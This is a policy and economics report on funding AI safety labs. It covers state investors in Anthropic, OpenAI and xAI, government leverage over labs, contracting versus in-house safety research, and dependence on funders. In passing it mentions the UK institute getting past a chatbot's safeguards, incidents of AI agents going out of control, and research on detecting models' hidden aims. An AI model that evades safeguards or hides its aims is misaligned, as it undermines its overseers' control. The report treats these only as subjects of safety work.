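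| GIC (Singapore) and Anthropic | Shares | Three rounds since 2025 | Over $4.5 billion | Plans to stay invested |
| Qatar Investment Authority and Anthropic | Shares | $13 billion round, September 2025 | Not public | Among the major backers |
| MGX and OpenAI | Shares | $122 billion round, March 2026 | Not public | Holds shares |
| MGX and xAI | Shares | $20 billion round, early 2026 | Not public | xAI has merged with SpaceX |
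| Humain (Saudi Arabia) and xAI | Shares | The same $20 billion round | $3 billion | Now holds SpaceX shares |
| Qatar's and Oman's funds and xAI | Shares | A round in December 2024 | Not public | xAI has merged with SpaceX |
| Stargate UAE | Data centre | Over $30 billion | Not public | First 200 megawatts due by the end of 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi and OpenAI | Services | Four agreements | Not public | One pilot running |
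| Estonia, Malta and OpenAI | Services | ChatGPT for schools or citizens | Not public | Estonia's rollout has begun |
| Chile and OpenAI | Cooperation | No sum | None committed | Signed in November 2026 |

The five rounds with published totals raised $250 billion. State funds are known to have supplied $7.5 billion of that, or 3%, which would run Lab C for four and a half months. The true share is certainly higher because MGX and Qatar haven't published their amounts. Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut* cites a Bloomberg report for the GIC figure, and Humain's figure comes from Fortune (2026).

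The reported figures for MGX's stake in Anthropic are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson claimed an unrealised gain of roughly $20 billion after Anthropic's first day of trading, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). Allowing for new shares issued since, a dollar invested in the February round was worth about four dollars by then, so MGX would have needed to invest at least $6.5 billion in that round, or much more in later ones, to gain $20 billion. Yet Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had reported talks about hundreds of millions. MGX may have invested far more than expected, or the spokesperson may have meant the value of the whole stake rather than the gain.

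None of that gain goes to Anthropic. The shares fell about 8.5% the next day, which would have cut at least $1.7 billion from the value of a stake worth $20 billion or more, but Anthropic's bank balance didn't change.

The cost of Stargate UAE is just as hard to interpret. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said it would cost over $30 billion, compared with a forecast of around $20 billion in spring 2025 (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). He was talking about a five-gigawatt campus, but Stargate UAE is only the first gigawatt of that campus (The National, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). The price per gigawatt is therefore over $6 billion if he meant the whole campus, or over $30 billion if he meant only Stargate UAE.

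By August the builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and promised to hand over capacity this year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). The two buildings account for 4% of the campus's planned 5 gigawatts. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, they could run less than a third of Lab C's 460,000 chips.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

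Anthropic initially refused money from the Gulf. In March 2024, when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, the company privately ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*. In July 2025, WIRED obtained a Slack message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

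Anthropic's CEO argued for taking Middle Eastern money because of its scale. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that staying on the frontier without it would be "substantially harder", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. That sum would fund Lab C for five years, and Anthropic's competitors were already courting the same investors. His argument depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than slightly behind it.

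Amodei made most of the objections himself. He said Anthropic would be enriching dictators, although he thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He also said that investors who might join a later round would have "some soft power", even without formal rights. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, quotes him as worrying that the largest sums might not be available "without agreeing to some of these other things". He described a race to the bottom in which labs gain by getting closer to Gulf governments. He regretted that the industry had no common position against it, which left Anthropic to deal with the problem alone.

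He proposed that Gulf investments be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that the investors got no leverage over the company. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and dismissed them as a "Comms Headache", according to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026).

The race to the bottom explains why a lab would take the money, but it would equally justify every later concession. The two limits would stop that process, but Amodei doubted that they were compatible with raising as much as possible.

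### What Anthropic did next

The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round about six weeks after the leak. The same week, Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models. An executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" (CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*). The two decisions can be reconciled because a passive shareholder, unlike a customer, does not get to use the technology. MGX then bought shares in both of Anthropic's 2026 rounds and in its initial public offering.

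Anthropic seems to have kept formal control away from these investors. *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that GIC owns about 1% of the company and that Spark Capital is the only venture firm known to have a board seat. Even a $20 billion gain for MGX would imply a stake of only about 1.5%. The founders hold just over half the votes on normal matters, and Zvi notes that the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust is set to elect a majority of the directors.

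It is harder to judge whether the investments stayed purely financial. The Intercept found internet records showing that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools. This is weak evidence, since many firms use Claude, but it means an investor may also be a customer. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser, and The Intercept cites reports linking him and G42 to surveillance of dissidents. A safety lab might reasonably refuse him as a customer even if it accepted his investment.

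Amodei's limits concerned the Gulf, but Singapore's involvement has also gone further than buying shares. Singapore's GIC has introduced Anthropic's managers to business leaders, helped the company expand abroad and invested in Ode, a firm that helps companies deploy Anthropic's technology. In August 2026 GIC, Anthropic and the asset manager Macquarie also formed a partnership to build data centres. A quarrel with GIC could now affect Anthropic's data centres and sales as well as its fundraising.

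With hindsight, Anthropic probably didn't need the Gulf's money to survive. By mid-2026 it had spent so little of what it had raised that it could have raised $20 billion less and still had a huge reserve, although the reserve helps persuade suppliers to sign long computing contracts. Amodei couldn't have known in July 2025 how quickly sales would grow. A lab that doesn't plan to have sales would need the money much more.

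### What an investor state can do without a board seat

A state fund's most useful source of influence over a lab is the next funding round. Suppose a fund says it will invest $20 billion a year in Lab C for three years, but commits only to the first year. Lab C has to book its second year's machines before the fund has paid for them, so the fund can then get concessions by delaying its decision. Anthropic is much less exposed to this pressure since its flotation, which raised many times what GIC has ever invested in it. Lab C could not easily sell shares to the public, because it has nothing to sell to customers.

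An investor with stakes in several labs can also threaten to put its next investment into a competitor. MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). This might make MGX more tolerant of safety delays than other shareholders, because customers tired of waiting for one lab's model would probably go to another lab that it partly owns. But it would have reason to oppose an agreement by all three labs to slow down together.

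Control over electricity gives a government that hosts a data centre a second way to put pressure on a lab. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan generation, transmission and much of the demand, which is one reason the country can build so quickly. It doesn't yet let companies sign their own contracts with power producers, so a lab there can't easily find another supplier if its connection is late. At full load, the first gigawatt of Stargate alone would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, so the state can give a technical reason for making a tenant wait.

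Permits work the same way. The state can be slow to approve a building, a backup generator or a foreign engineer's visa without mentioning the model's behaviour. If a quarter of Lab C's computing were at one site, a three-month delay would leave it without $750 million worth of computing, and it would still have to pay its staff.

A host government can also be unable to protect data centres from attack. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April the Iranian military named Stargate as a target in a video. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites with air defences and underground facilities. The new design may be safer, but large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

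### What the home government can do

American labs that use foreign data centres also need permission from the US government. The seller of advanced AI chips must get an export licence from the US Commerce Department to ship them to countries such as the UAE, and the department can set conditions on who uses the chips and how the site protects them. It can also refuse a licence each time the operator needs more chips.

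The first batch of chips for the UAE had arrived by May 2026, about a year after the two governments unveiled the campus (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). In September The Information reported that G42 was considering US ownership to protect its access to chips. If G42 would consider changing its owners to keep its chip licences, those licences give the US government strong leverage over the company.

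The Commerce Department can restrict models too, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar actions could follow, according to Business Standard. The department also supports OpenAI's partnership with Chile through a programme that promotes American AI abroad. A lab on bad terms with the administration could therefore lose foreign sales while the government helps a competitor sell abroad.

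The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, access to secret technical information or a say in important decisions. The committee can impose conditions on the deal, and the president can block it. A purely financial investment is much less likely to fall within these rules. Amodei's limit therefore suits investors who want to avoid a review, and a lab that wants to refuse a fund a board seat can tell it that the seat would attract a review.

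### Many small state customers

A lab could reduce these risks by selling to many states. Suppose each state has a 5% chance every year of leaving because the lab refuses a demand. A lab whose only customer is one state has a 5% chance each year of losing all its revenue. If it instead has 20 customers that pay equal amounts and decide independently, its chance of losing at least a fifth of its revenue in a year is 1.6%.

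The same calculation supports the main objection. The lab with 20 customers has a 64% chance of at least one such dispute in any given year, so its managers would be arguing with some government in most years. The governments' demands could also conflict. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* lists both Estonia and Kazakhstan in the first group of the company's education programme, and the two governments are unlikely to agree on what a chatbot should tell pupils about politics. A lab can build a separate version for each country, but this costs money, and other governments can cite any concession as a precedent.

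Many small customers still seem safer than one large one, provided the lab publishes the same limits for all of them and can afford to lose any one of them. But an American export restriction could cut off every foreign customer at once, so foreign sales protect a lab far better against losing its home government's contracts than against that government's regulations.

Small states are also too small to fund Lab C. A country that bought subscriptions for 500,000 people at $15 a month each would pay $90 million a year. Even if serving those users cost nothing, Lab C would need about 220 such customers, which is more than the number of countries. Six could fund Lab B, but it would then be running a chatbot service for three million people.

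### Would investors stay without products?

State funds have explained their investments in Anthropic mainly by pointing to its customers. When GIC (2026) announced that it had co-led the February round, it called the company the "clear category leader in enterprise AI" and noted that more than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier. A person familiar with the Qatari fund's deal told Semafor that the fund was attracted by Anthropic's position in business AI and code generation (*Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round*, 2025). GIC also praised Anthropic's approach to safety, and may well have meant it, but it was investing in a company whose run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years.

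Investors sometimes back a lab with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, but they hope for large profits later. If a fund gave Lab C $20 billion at the start of each year for five years and wanted a modest 8% annual return, its stake would have to be worth about $127 billion at the end. A buyer would have to believe in future sales to pay that price. The fund's manager would also have to explain why it hadn't invested in a company like Anthropic, where GIC's $4.5 billion had grown to about $15 billion at the flotation price.

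A state might accept a poor financial return in exchange for other benefits. The UAE, for example, wants to turn its oil wealth into technological influence, so it might fund a lab without products in return for data centres on its territory, early access to models or training for its engineers. Those are presumably among the "other things" that worried Amodei. A lab that refused to provide them would be asking the state for a gift of tens of billions of dollars.

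Even MGX may have limited freedom to make such a gift. In July it raised $49 billion from outside investors around the world for its AI fund, which also holds shares in TikTok and the crypto exchange Binance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. If the fund backed a lab that never sold anything, those investors would share the losses while Abu Dhabi got the influence.

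## Building inside government or contracting a private lab

A government that wants safety research can hire researchers itself instead of paying a lab, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute. The institute's yearly budget of £66 million, about $89 million, is larger than the whole published market for outside safety research. A lab seeking a contract therefore has to explain why it would do the work better than civil servants.

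### What a contractor cuts

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents the best-known theory of this choice, and is mainly about whether companies should run prisons. It assumes that a contract can't specify everything the government wants. A prison contract can set the number of guards, for example, but not how sensibly they will behave in a riot. Whoever runs the service can cut costs, usually at some loss of quality, and can also improve quality, both in ways the contract doesn't specify.

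Let *e* be the effort that goes into cutting costs. It saves *c*(*e*) and does *b*(*e*) of damage to quality. The effort that goes into improving quality is *i*, and the improvement is worth *β*(*i*) after its own extra costs. Both kinds of effort would ideally continue until the last unit only just paid for itself:

*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 and *β*′(*i*) = 1.

A contractor on a fixed price keeps the whole saving and bears none of the damage. If it finds an improvement, it has to bargain with the government for extra money, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The contractor therefore stops at

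*c*′(*e*) = 1 and ½*β*′(*i*) = 1,

which means it cuts too much and improves too little.

A government employee needs permission for either change, so the damage counts, but the employee gets less of the reward. If the government replaced the employee, it would lose a share *λ* of the value of the employee's ideas. The employee stops at

(*λ*/2)[*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*)] = 1 and (*λ*/2)*β*′(*i*) = 1.

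Employees cut costs too little. They also make fewer improvements than a contractor would, unless they are irreplaceable (*λ* = 1), in which case they make as many.

In this example, a team tests new AI models, and its savings and improvements are worth 4√*e* and 4√*i* million dollars, using invented formulas. The table shows how much better off everyone is than with the basic service in the contract, after subtracting the cost of the effort.

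| Quality lost for each dollar saved | Contractor | Employee, *λ* = ½ | Irreplaceable employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 cents | $5.0 million | $2.7 million | $4.7 million |
| 75 cents | $1.0 million | $1.9 million | $3.2 million |

Under these formulas, the contractor is the better choice as long as each dollar saved lowers the value of quality by less than about 63 cents. If the employee is irreplaceable, the limit falls to 33 cents.

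Safety testing probably belongs in the lower row. If an auditor cuts corners to save money, nobody may notice until a dangerous model gets through, and the damage could be many times the saving. Hart and colleagues accept that this can happen but exclude it from their model. The best safety researchers are also hard to replace, which strengthens the case for employing them directly.

The best argument for contracting a private lab is that safety research badly needs new ideas. Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers for weapons because innovation matters greatly in weapons design and a contract can state how a weapon must perform. AI safety needs innovation just as much, but its results are about as hard to specify in a contract as good treatment of prisoners.

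The type of contract matters too. The model doesn't cover cost-reimbursement contracts, under which a lab can't keep what it saves and so has little reason to cut corners. These contracts are expensive, as American health care showed when hospitals were paid this way. In 2026 the US government made fixed prices the default, which moved research towards the kind of contract under which labs are most tempted to cut costs unseen. Nonprofits are tempted too, since they can use money saved on a dull testing contract to pay for research they care about more.

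A government can inspect its contractors, but they don't always cooperate. Hart and colleagues describe ESMOR, a company that ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey and told its guards not to share information with the government officials working there.

### Four forms

| Form | Money | Staff | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government unit | A share of a department's budget | Mostly civil servants | Ministers can change its priorities at any time |
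| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The government owns the site and machines, and pays the operator's costs plus a fee | Employees of the operator, most of whom stay when the operator changes | The agency sets the programme; the operator hires and manages |
| Federally funded research centre | An agency agrees to sponsor the centre for up to five years at a time, and funds its work year by year | Employees of a nonprofit, university or company | The sponsor approves the work; the parent organisation manages it |
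| Ordinary contract | Payment for costs or for results | The lab's own employees | The contract decides, and the lab decides whatever it leaves open |

The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The University of California ran Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, from 1943 until 2006, and a partnership that includes the university runs it now. The contractor-run laboratories can pay more than the civil service and can spend up to about 6% of their budgets on research they choose, compared with SRI's 2%. In law, these 16 laboratories are also federally funded research centres, so the two forms overlap.

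RAND and MITRE, both nonprofits, run research centres of this kind without a government-owned laboratory. Such a centre can see confidential government and company information that an ordinary contractor couldn't. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with private firms for other federal work. These terms suit an evaluator, which needs companies to trust it with unreleased models. NIST, the agency responsible for testing frontier models, already sponsors a cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs, so it knows how to set one up.

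The drawback is that Lab A, as a research centre with one sponsor, would depend on that sponsor for nearly all its income, and the agreement wouldn't oblige Congress to provide the money each year. MITRE laid off more than 400 people in 2025 after the government cancelled some of its contracts.

### The British institute

The AI Security Institute had received £360 million of government money by May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and has more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury announced another £120 million in October in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the new money is spread over three years, it will raise the institute's budget by about 60%.

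The institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, its parent ministry. The Star reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and that its team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute also measured how well models could carry out a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. It published a study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions, and it gives away Inspect, its software for running tests.

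Outside labs could do much of this work, but few could brief the prime minister and expect him to act. On 30 November the institute published a letter from its directors to Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). It warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham quoted the warning to a parliamentary committee the same day. He then made AI safety a priority for Britain's G20 presidency, and the institute will publish proposed international standards for discussion (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

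The institute has no regulatory power, however, and companies don't tell it how they trained their models. It also keeps much of its research private, whereas an outside lab could negotiate a right to publish.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about an eighth of the British institute's budget. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that it could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The 2027 budget request would give the centre more money but cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14% overall, based on the figures in Gates and Szakal, so other parts of the agency may resent the centre's increase.

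In Britain, much of the new safety money is going to government bodies. The autumn Budget included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control (Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026)). Outside suppliers can compete for part of an extra £60 million for government research purchases, but that money must also cover health and social care.

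### Pay and hiring

Most of the institute's technical job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to an advertisement copied by Jobs Radar. This includes a base salary and an allowance for technical talent. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to the employee's pension. An employee paid £145,000 would receive about $252,000 in pay and pension contributions, even if all of the pay were base salary. Lab A spends an average of $289,000 per person, and AI companies offer their best researchers millions.

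The government could afford to pay more. Doubling the salaries of 100 people on £145,000 would cost £14.5 million a year, less than a quarter of the institute's budget. The obstacle is that ministers would have to defend paying a researcher more than the prime minister. A contract with a private lab avoids this problem, because the lab's salaries appear in public accounts only as part of a larger price.

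Many staff took large pay cuts to join the institute for what some call a "tour of duty", a temporary stint in government. The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. A private lab also loses people, but it can offer raises to keep them.

Applicants for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. The US federal government takes about 100 days on average to hire someone, but DARPA took more than three times as long to award its SABER contract. An agency starting from nothing can therefore have its first researcher at work months before an outside lab has a contract. Once the lab has the contract, it can usually add people faster than the agency can.

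### Clearances and access to models

The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. But a standard security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually ten. A contractor's staff face similar checks if they need access to the same secrets. An agency that wants the best researchers from abroad, whether it hires them or contracts a lab, should therefore separate the classified work from the rest.

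Governments have an advantage in getting access to unreleased models, but they can lose it. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The British government replied that the institute had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

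The US government may have been the cause. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute said Anthropic had told it that nobody outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. By October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

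A private lab in the US might have kept its access during that dispute. But a company takes less risk in ignoring a private evaluator than in ignoring a government. The British agreements are voluntary, so a law requiring access would help the institute more than a larger budget would.

Money also limits testing, even once access is secure. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's finding that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do. A fixed-price contract would encourage this kind of cost-cutting. A government that hires a contractor for such tests should set a minimum amount of computing for each test and pay for it separately.

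### Surviving an election

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the British institute in November 2023. It has survived the Labour victory of July 2024 and Burnham's arrival as prime minister two years later. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, said the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. His examples didn't include loss of control, but the 2026 letter to Burnham was mainly about it, so the institute evidently kept working on it.

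The US AI Safety Institute also survived a change of government under a new name. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the renamed centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Government units seem to outlast their original missions. The centre still tests models, but its job now includes promoting American AI.

Ministers can still influence a lab that is outside government. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is a charity with its own trustees. In July 2025 the science secretary wrote to its chair proposing that it shift its focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability (Lloyd (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*). Ministers could press for this change without taking over the charity because they provided much of its money.

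### Can a government train its own model?

Governments can already pay for good mid-sized models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes open language models that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the national supercomputing centre. The largest has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training usually takes about six calculations per parameter per token, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ for this model. If each chip managed 300 trillion calculations a second, the run would have taken 5.8 million chip-hours and cost $17.5 million at $3 per chip-hour. That equals three weeks of Lab B's computing. The estimate excludes salaries, failed runs and the cost of building the supercomputer.

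Apertus did about as well as other open models of its size on general language tests, but it was weaker at mathematics and programming and far behind the best commercial models. Its developers published their data and methods, which helps researchers study how training shapes a model's behaviour, but they can't use Apertus to find out what a frontier model might do.

The United States has a bigger project, but its aim is to speed up science. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which is meant to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI models and automated experiments. The order set a target of August 2026 for demonstrating the system on at least one scientific problem, but provided no money. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million of investments, which would run Lab B for less than eight months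 or Lab C for six days. It also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The Genesis Mission therefore depends partly on private frontier models, though the government's own computers could eventually do more of the work. In October 2025 the Energy Department and NVIDIA announced plans for a system with 100,000 chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. That is more than a fifth as many as Lab C uses, but the scientists who need the system for physics and medicine would object to using all of it for one AI model.

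### A public frontier lab

Several groups have proposed that governments build a frontier lab of their own. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a European "CERN for AI" in 2025, named after the physics laboratory that many countries share. The centre estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, or roughly $12 billion a year. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested in 2023 that an international body should be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

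The European proposal would cost about 60% of Lab C's budget. A US public lab's budget of $20 billion a year would equal 13% of federal research and development spending and be about 1,800 times the budget of the centre that now tests frontier models. A legislature could fund a lab it considered urgent, but it would have to renew the funding every year.

The lab would also need researchers who can earn millions elsewhere. A government-owned laboratory run by a contractor looks like the best way to hire them, since the contractor could pay more than the civil service while the state kept the computers and the model. But the contractor should not be an AI company, because it would learn the laboratory's methods and could use them in its own products.

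Concentrated power is a more serious objection to contracting a private lab than cost is. Hart and colleagues argue that governments should not privatise nuclear weapons because a private owner could withhold them in an emergency or use them to threaten the country. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it may have to wait until a private contractor breaks its contract before acting, which could be too late. If frontier AI becomes as dangerous as a weapon, the same reasoning favours public ownership.

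But that argument holds only if the government can be trusted. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in 2024 that merging Western AI projects into one would probably be a mistake, largely because competing projects limit one another's power. A president with the only frontier model would face fewer checks than a company does now. Public ownership also wouldn't remove the pressure to hurry. The congressional commission wanted its project in order to beat China, and a lab in that race might have even less freedom to delay a release than one with customers.

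A shared international lab would reduce the danger of one government abusing it, but the members would have to agree on who could use the model and who could switch it off. CERN's members can share its results because its particle physics research can't be used to seize power.

### Which tasks suit which form

A government should do the work itself if the work involves secrets or official decisions, or if the government's needs change from week to week. It can redirect its own employees the same day, while a contractor can charge for every change. An outside lab is better if the work depends more on new ideas than on following instructions. The government should reimburse the lab's costs when it can't define good results, and use a fixed price only when it can check the results.

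| Task | Best form | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advising ministers on whether a model is too dangerous to release | Government unit | The decision is official, and the evidence may be classified |
| Responding to a sudden AI incident | Government unit | Nobody can write the task down in advance |
| Training or storing a dangerous model for the state | Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The state keeps the model, and the operator can pay for scarce skills |
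| Testing several companies' unreleased models for many years | Federally funded research centre | Companies need to trust it with their secrets |
| Running tests whose results another team can check | Fixed-price contract | Repeat tests can expose cost-cutting |
| Looking for new ways to detect hidden aims | Grant or cost-reimbursement contract with an outside lab | Researchers need freedom, and nobody can specify the result |
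| Checking a public lab's own models | Outside lab that a foundation pays | The government shouldn't choose its own examiner |

Lab A should offer a government both the checkable tests and the open-ended research, but ask for separate contracts so that neither rewards shortcuts in the work covered by the other. Lab B's best chance is to partner with a national laboratory, which already has large computers and security guards. A government willing to fund all of Lab C would have good reason to own it.

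## Combining the sources and writing terms that protect the mission

A private lab will usually have to combine several payers, and it should expect some to refuse and others to pay late. It can estimate its first-year income by multiplying each request by the chance of success and by the fraction of the year left when payments start. If Lab A asks donors for $12 million, has a 75% chance of getting it and waits two months for payments to start, it should count 12 × 0.75 × 10/12, or $7.5 million.

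Each cell below gives the amount to count, with the request and the chance of success in brackets.

| Source | Months before payments start | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donors | 2 | 7.5 (12 at 75%) | 25 (60 at 50%) | 50 (240 at 25%) |
| Research grants and contracts | 6 | 1 (5 at 40%) | 2 (10 at 40%) | 2 (10 at 40%) |
| One large government order | 9 | 0.2 (20 at 4%) | 2.5 (100 at 10%) | 5 (400 at 5%) |
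| Free computing | 3 | 0.9 (4 at 30%) | 3 (40 at 10%) | 2 (140 at 2%) |
| State money that needs no return | 6 | 0 | 2.5 (100 at 5%) | 100 (5,000 at 4%) |
| Prizes | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total to count | | 9.6 | 35 | 159 |
| Budget | | 20 | 500 | 20,000 |
| Gap | | 10.4 | 465 | 19,841 |

*Millions of dollars, first year.*

The chances and delays are guesses, and a reader with better ones should use them. The requests rest on these assumptions:

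- Lab A needs five or six good grants a year from donors. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of about $2.2 million to an evaluation group. In a call for work on AI evaluations, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to give $0.2 million to $5 million per project over six months to two years. Labs B and C ask donors for five and twenty times as much as Lab A.
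- Lab A tries to win a tenth of the published market for outside safety research. Labs B and C try for a fifth.
- The government orders are a year of testing for Lab A, a $100 million contract for Lab B, and a quarter of NASA's $1.6 billion cargo contract for Lab C.
- The free computing is roughly the largest UK award for Lab A, the largest EU award for Lab B, and the whole of Isambard-AI for Lab C.
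- Lab C asks a state for half of what MGX plans to spend on AI in a year, and the state has to accept that it won't get the money back.

Once all the payments have started, the gap shrinks to $7 million for Lab A and $447 million for Lab B. Even if every payer agreed and paid from January, the larger labs would still fall short, Lab B by $190 million and Lab C by $14.2 billion.

These totals are averages, so a lab could receive much less. A 10% chance of $100 million will probably bring in nothing, so Lab B should not hire anyone based on it. Even Lab A's donations are less secure than they look. If its $12 million would come from four foundations that each independently have a 75% chance of giving $3 million, there is a 26% chance that it gets $6 million or less.

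Lab A's easiest way to close the gap is to find one very generous donor, but it could then come to depend on that donor. The research group Epoch AI has such a donor in Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the foundation in October 2026 alone, enough to run Lab A for more than 13 months. The foundation also gave about 96% of the donations with published amounts on that list, which goes back to 2022. The list omits small gifts and client payments, so the foundation's true share of Epoch AI's income is lower, but Epoch AI would struggle without it.

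### What makes a lab dependent

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) set out resource dependence theory, which holds that organisations tend to comply with whoever controls the resources they need to survive. An organisation depends more on an outsider when the resource is more important, when the outsider has more freedom to decide who gets it and how they use it, and when there are fewer other suppliers.

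A resource's importance to an organisation depends on its share of everything the organisation uses and on how long the organisation could work without it. Electricity, for example, is a small part of a hospital's budget, but the hospital can't operate without it.

An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money can still depend on them. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. If one company withdrew access to an unreleased model, METR could not get that model anywhere else. A lab planning for its dependence on others should therefore list access, computing and permits alongside its cash income.

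Agencies can also depend on the organizations they fund. An agency that can find only one or two suppliers of a service it needs has reason to tolerate criticism from them. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) cites a 1991 study of New York State in which agencies and nonprofits reported almost equal dependence on each other. A safety lab has less of this protection if many firms compete for the same work, as with the UK's testing contract, which drew 18 bidders.

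Pfeffer and Salancik thought managers could reduce dependence by finding other suppliers, building up stocks or signing long contracts. They could also bring the outsider into the organisation, for example by giving it a board seat. That may maintain funding, but it is not worth it for an evaluator, because the funder then hears about awkward findings before anyone else.

### Does government money silence nonprofits?

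Chaves and colleagues tested the fear that government funding discourages nonprofits from challenging the government. They used interviews at 1,236 American religious congregations, about 3% of which received government money for social services, and asked about eight political activities, such as registering voters and organising demonstrations. Among people whose congregations took government money, 64% attended one that had told worshippers about opportunities for political activity, compared with 36% of people in other congregations.

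Congregations that are active in their communities might be more likely both to seek grants and to engage in politics, so the researchers controlled for community involvement. They also followed nonprofits in Minneapolis–St. Paul over time to see whether government money predicted a later change in political activity. In both groups, government funding had either a positive effect on political activity or none. *Fear the Government?* (2016) pooled 218 estimates from 38 studies and found a slight positive association between government funding and advocacy.

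European data are less reassuring. Among about 1,250 nonprofits that reported figures to the EU's lobbying register, those that got more of their money from national governments tended to lobby less. The predicted share of the budget spent on lobbying fell from 35% for a group with no national government money to 23% for a group funded entirely by it. EU money made no clear difference. The pattern may arise because outspoken groups avoid national grants, but it gives a lab some reason to prefer an international funder.

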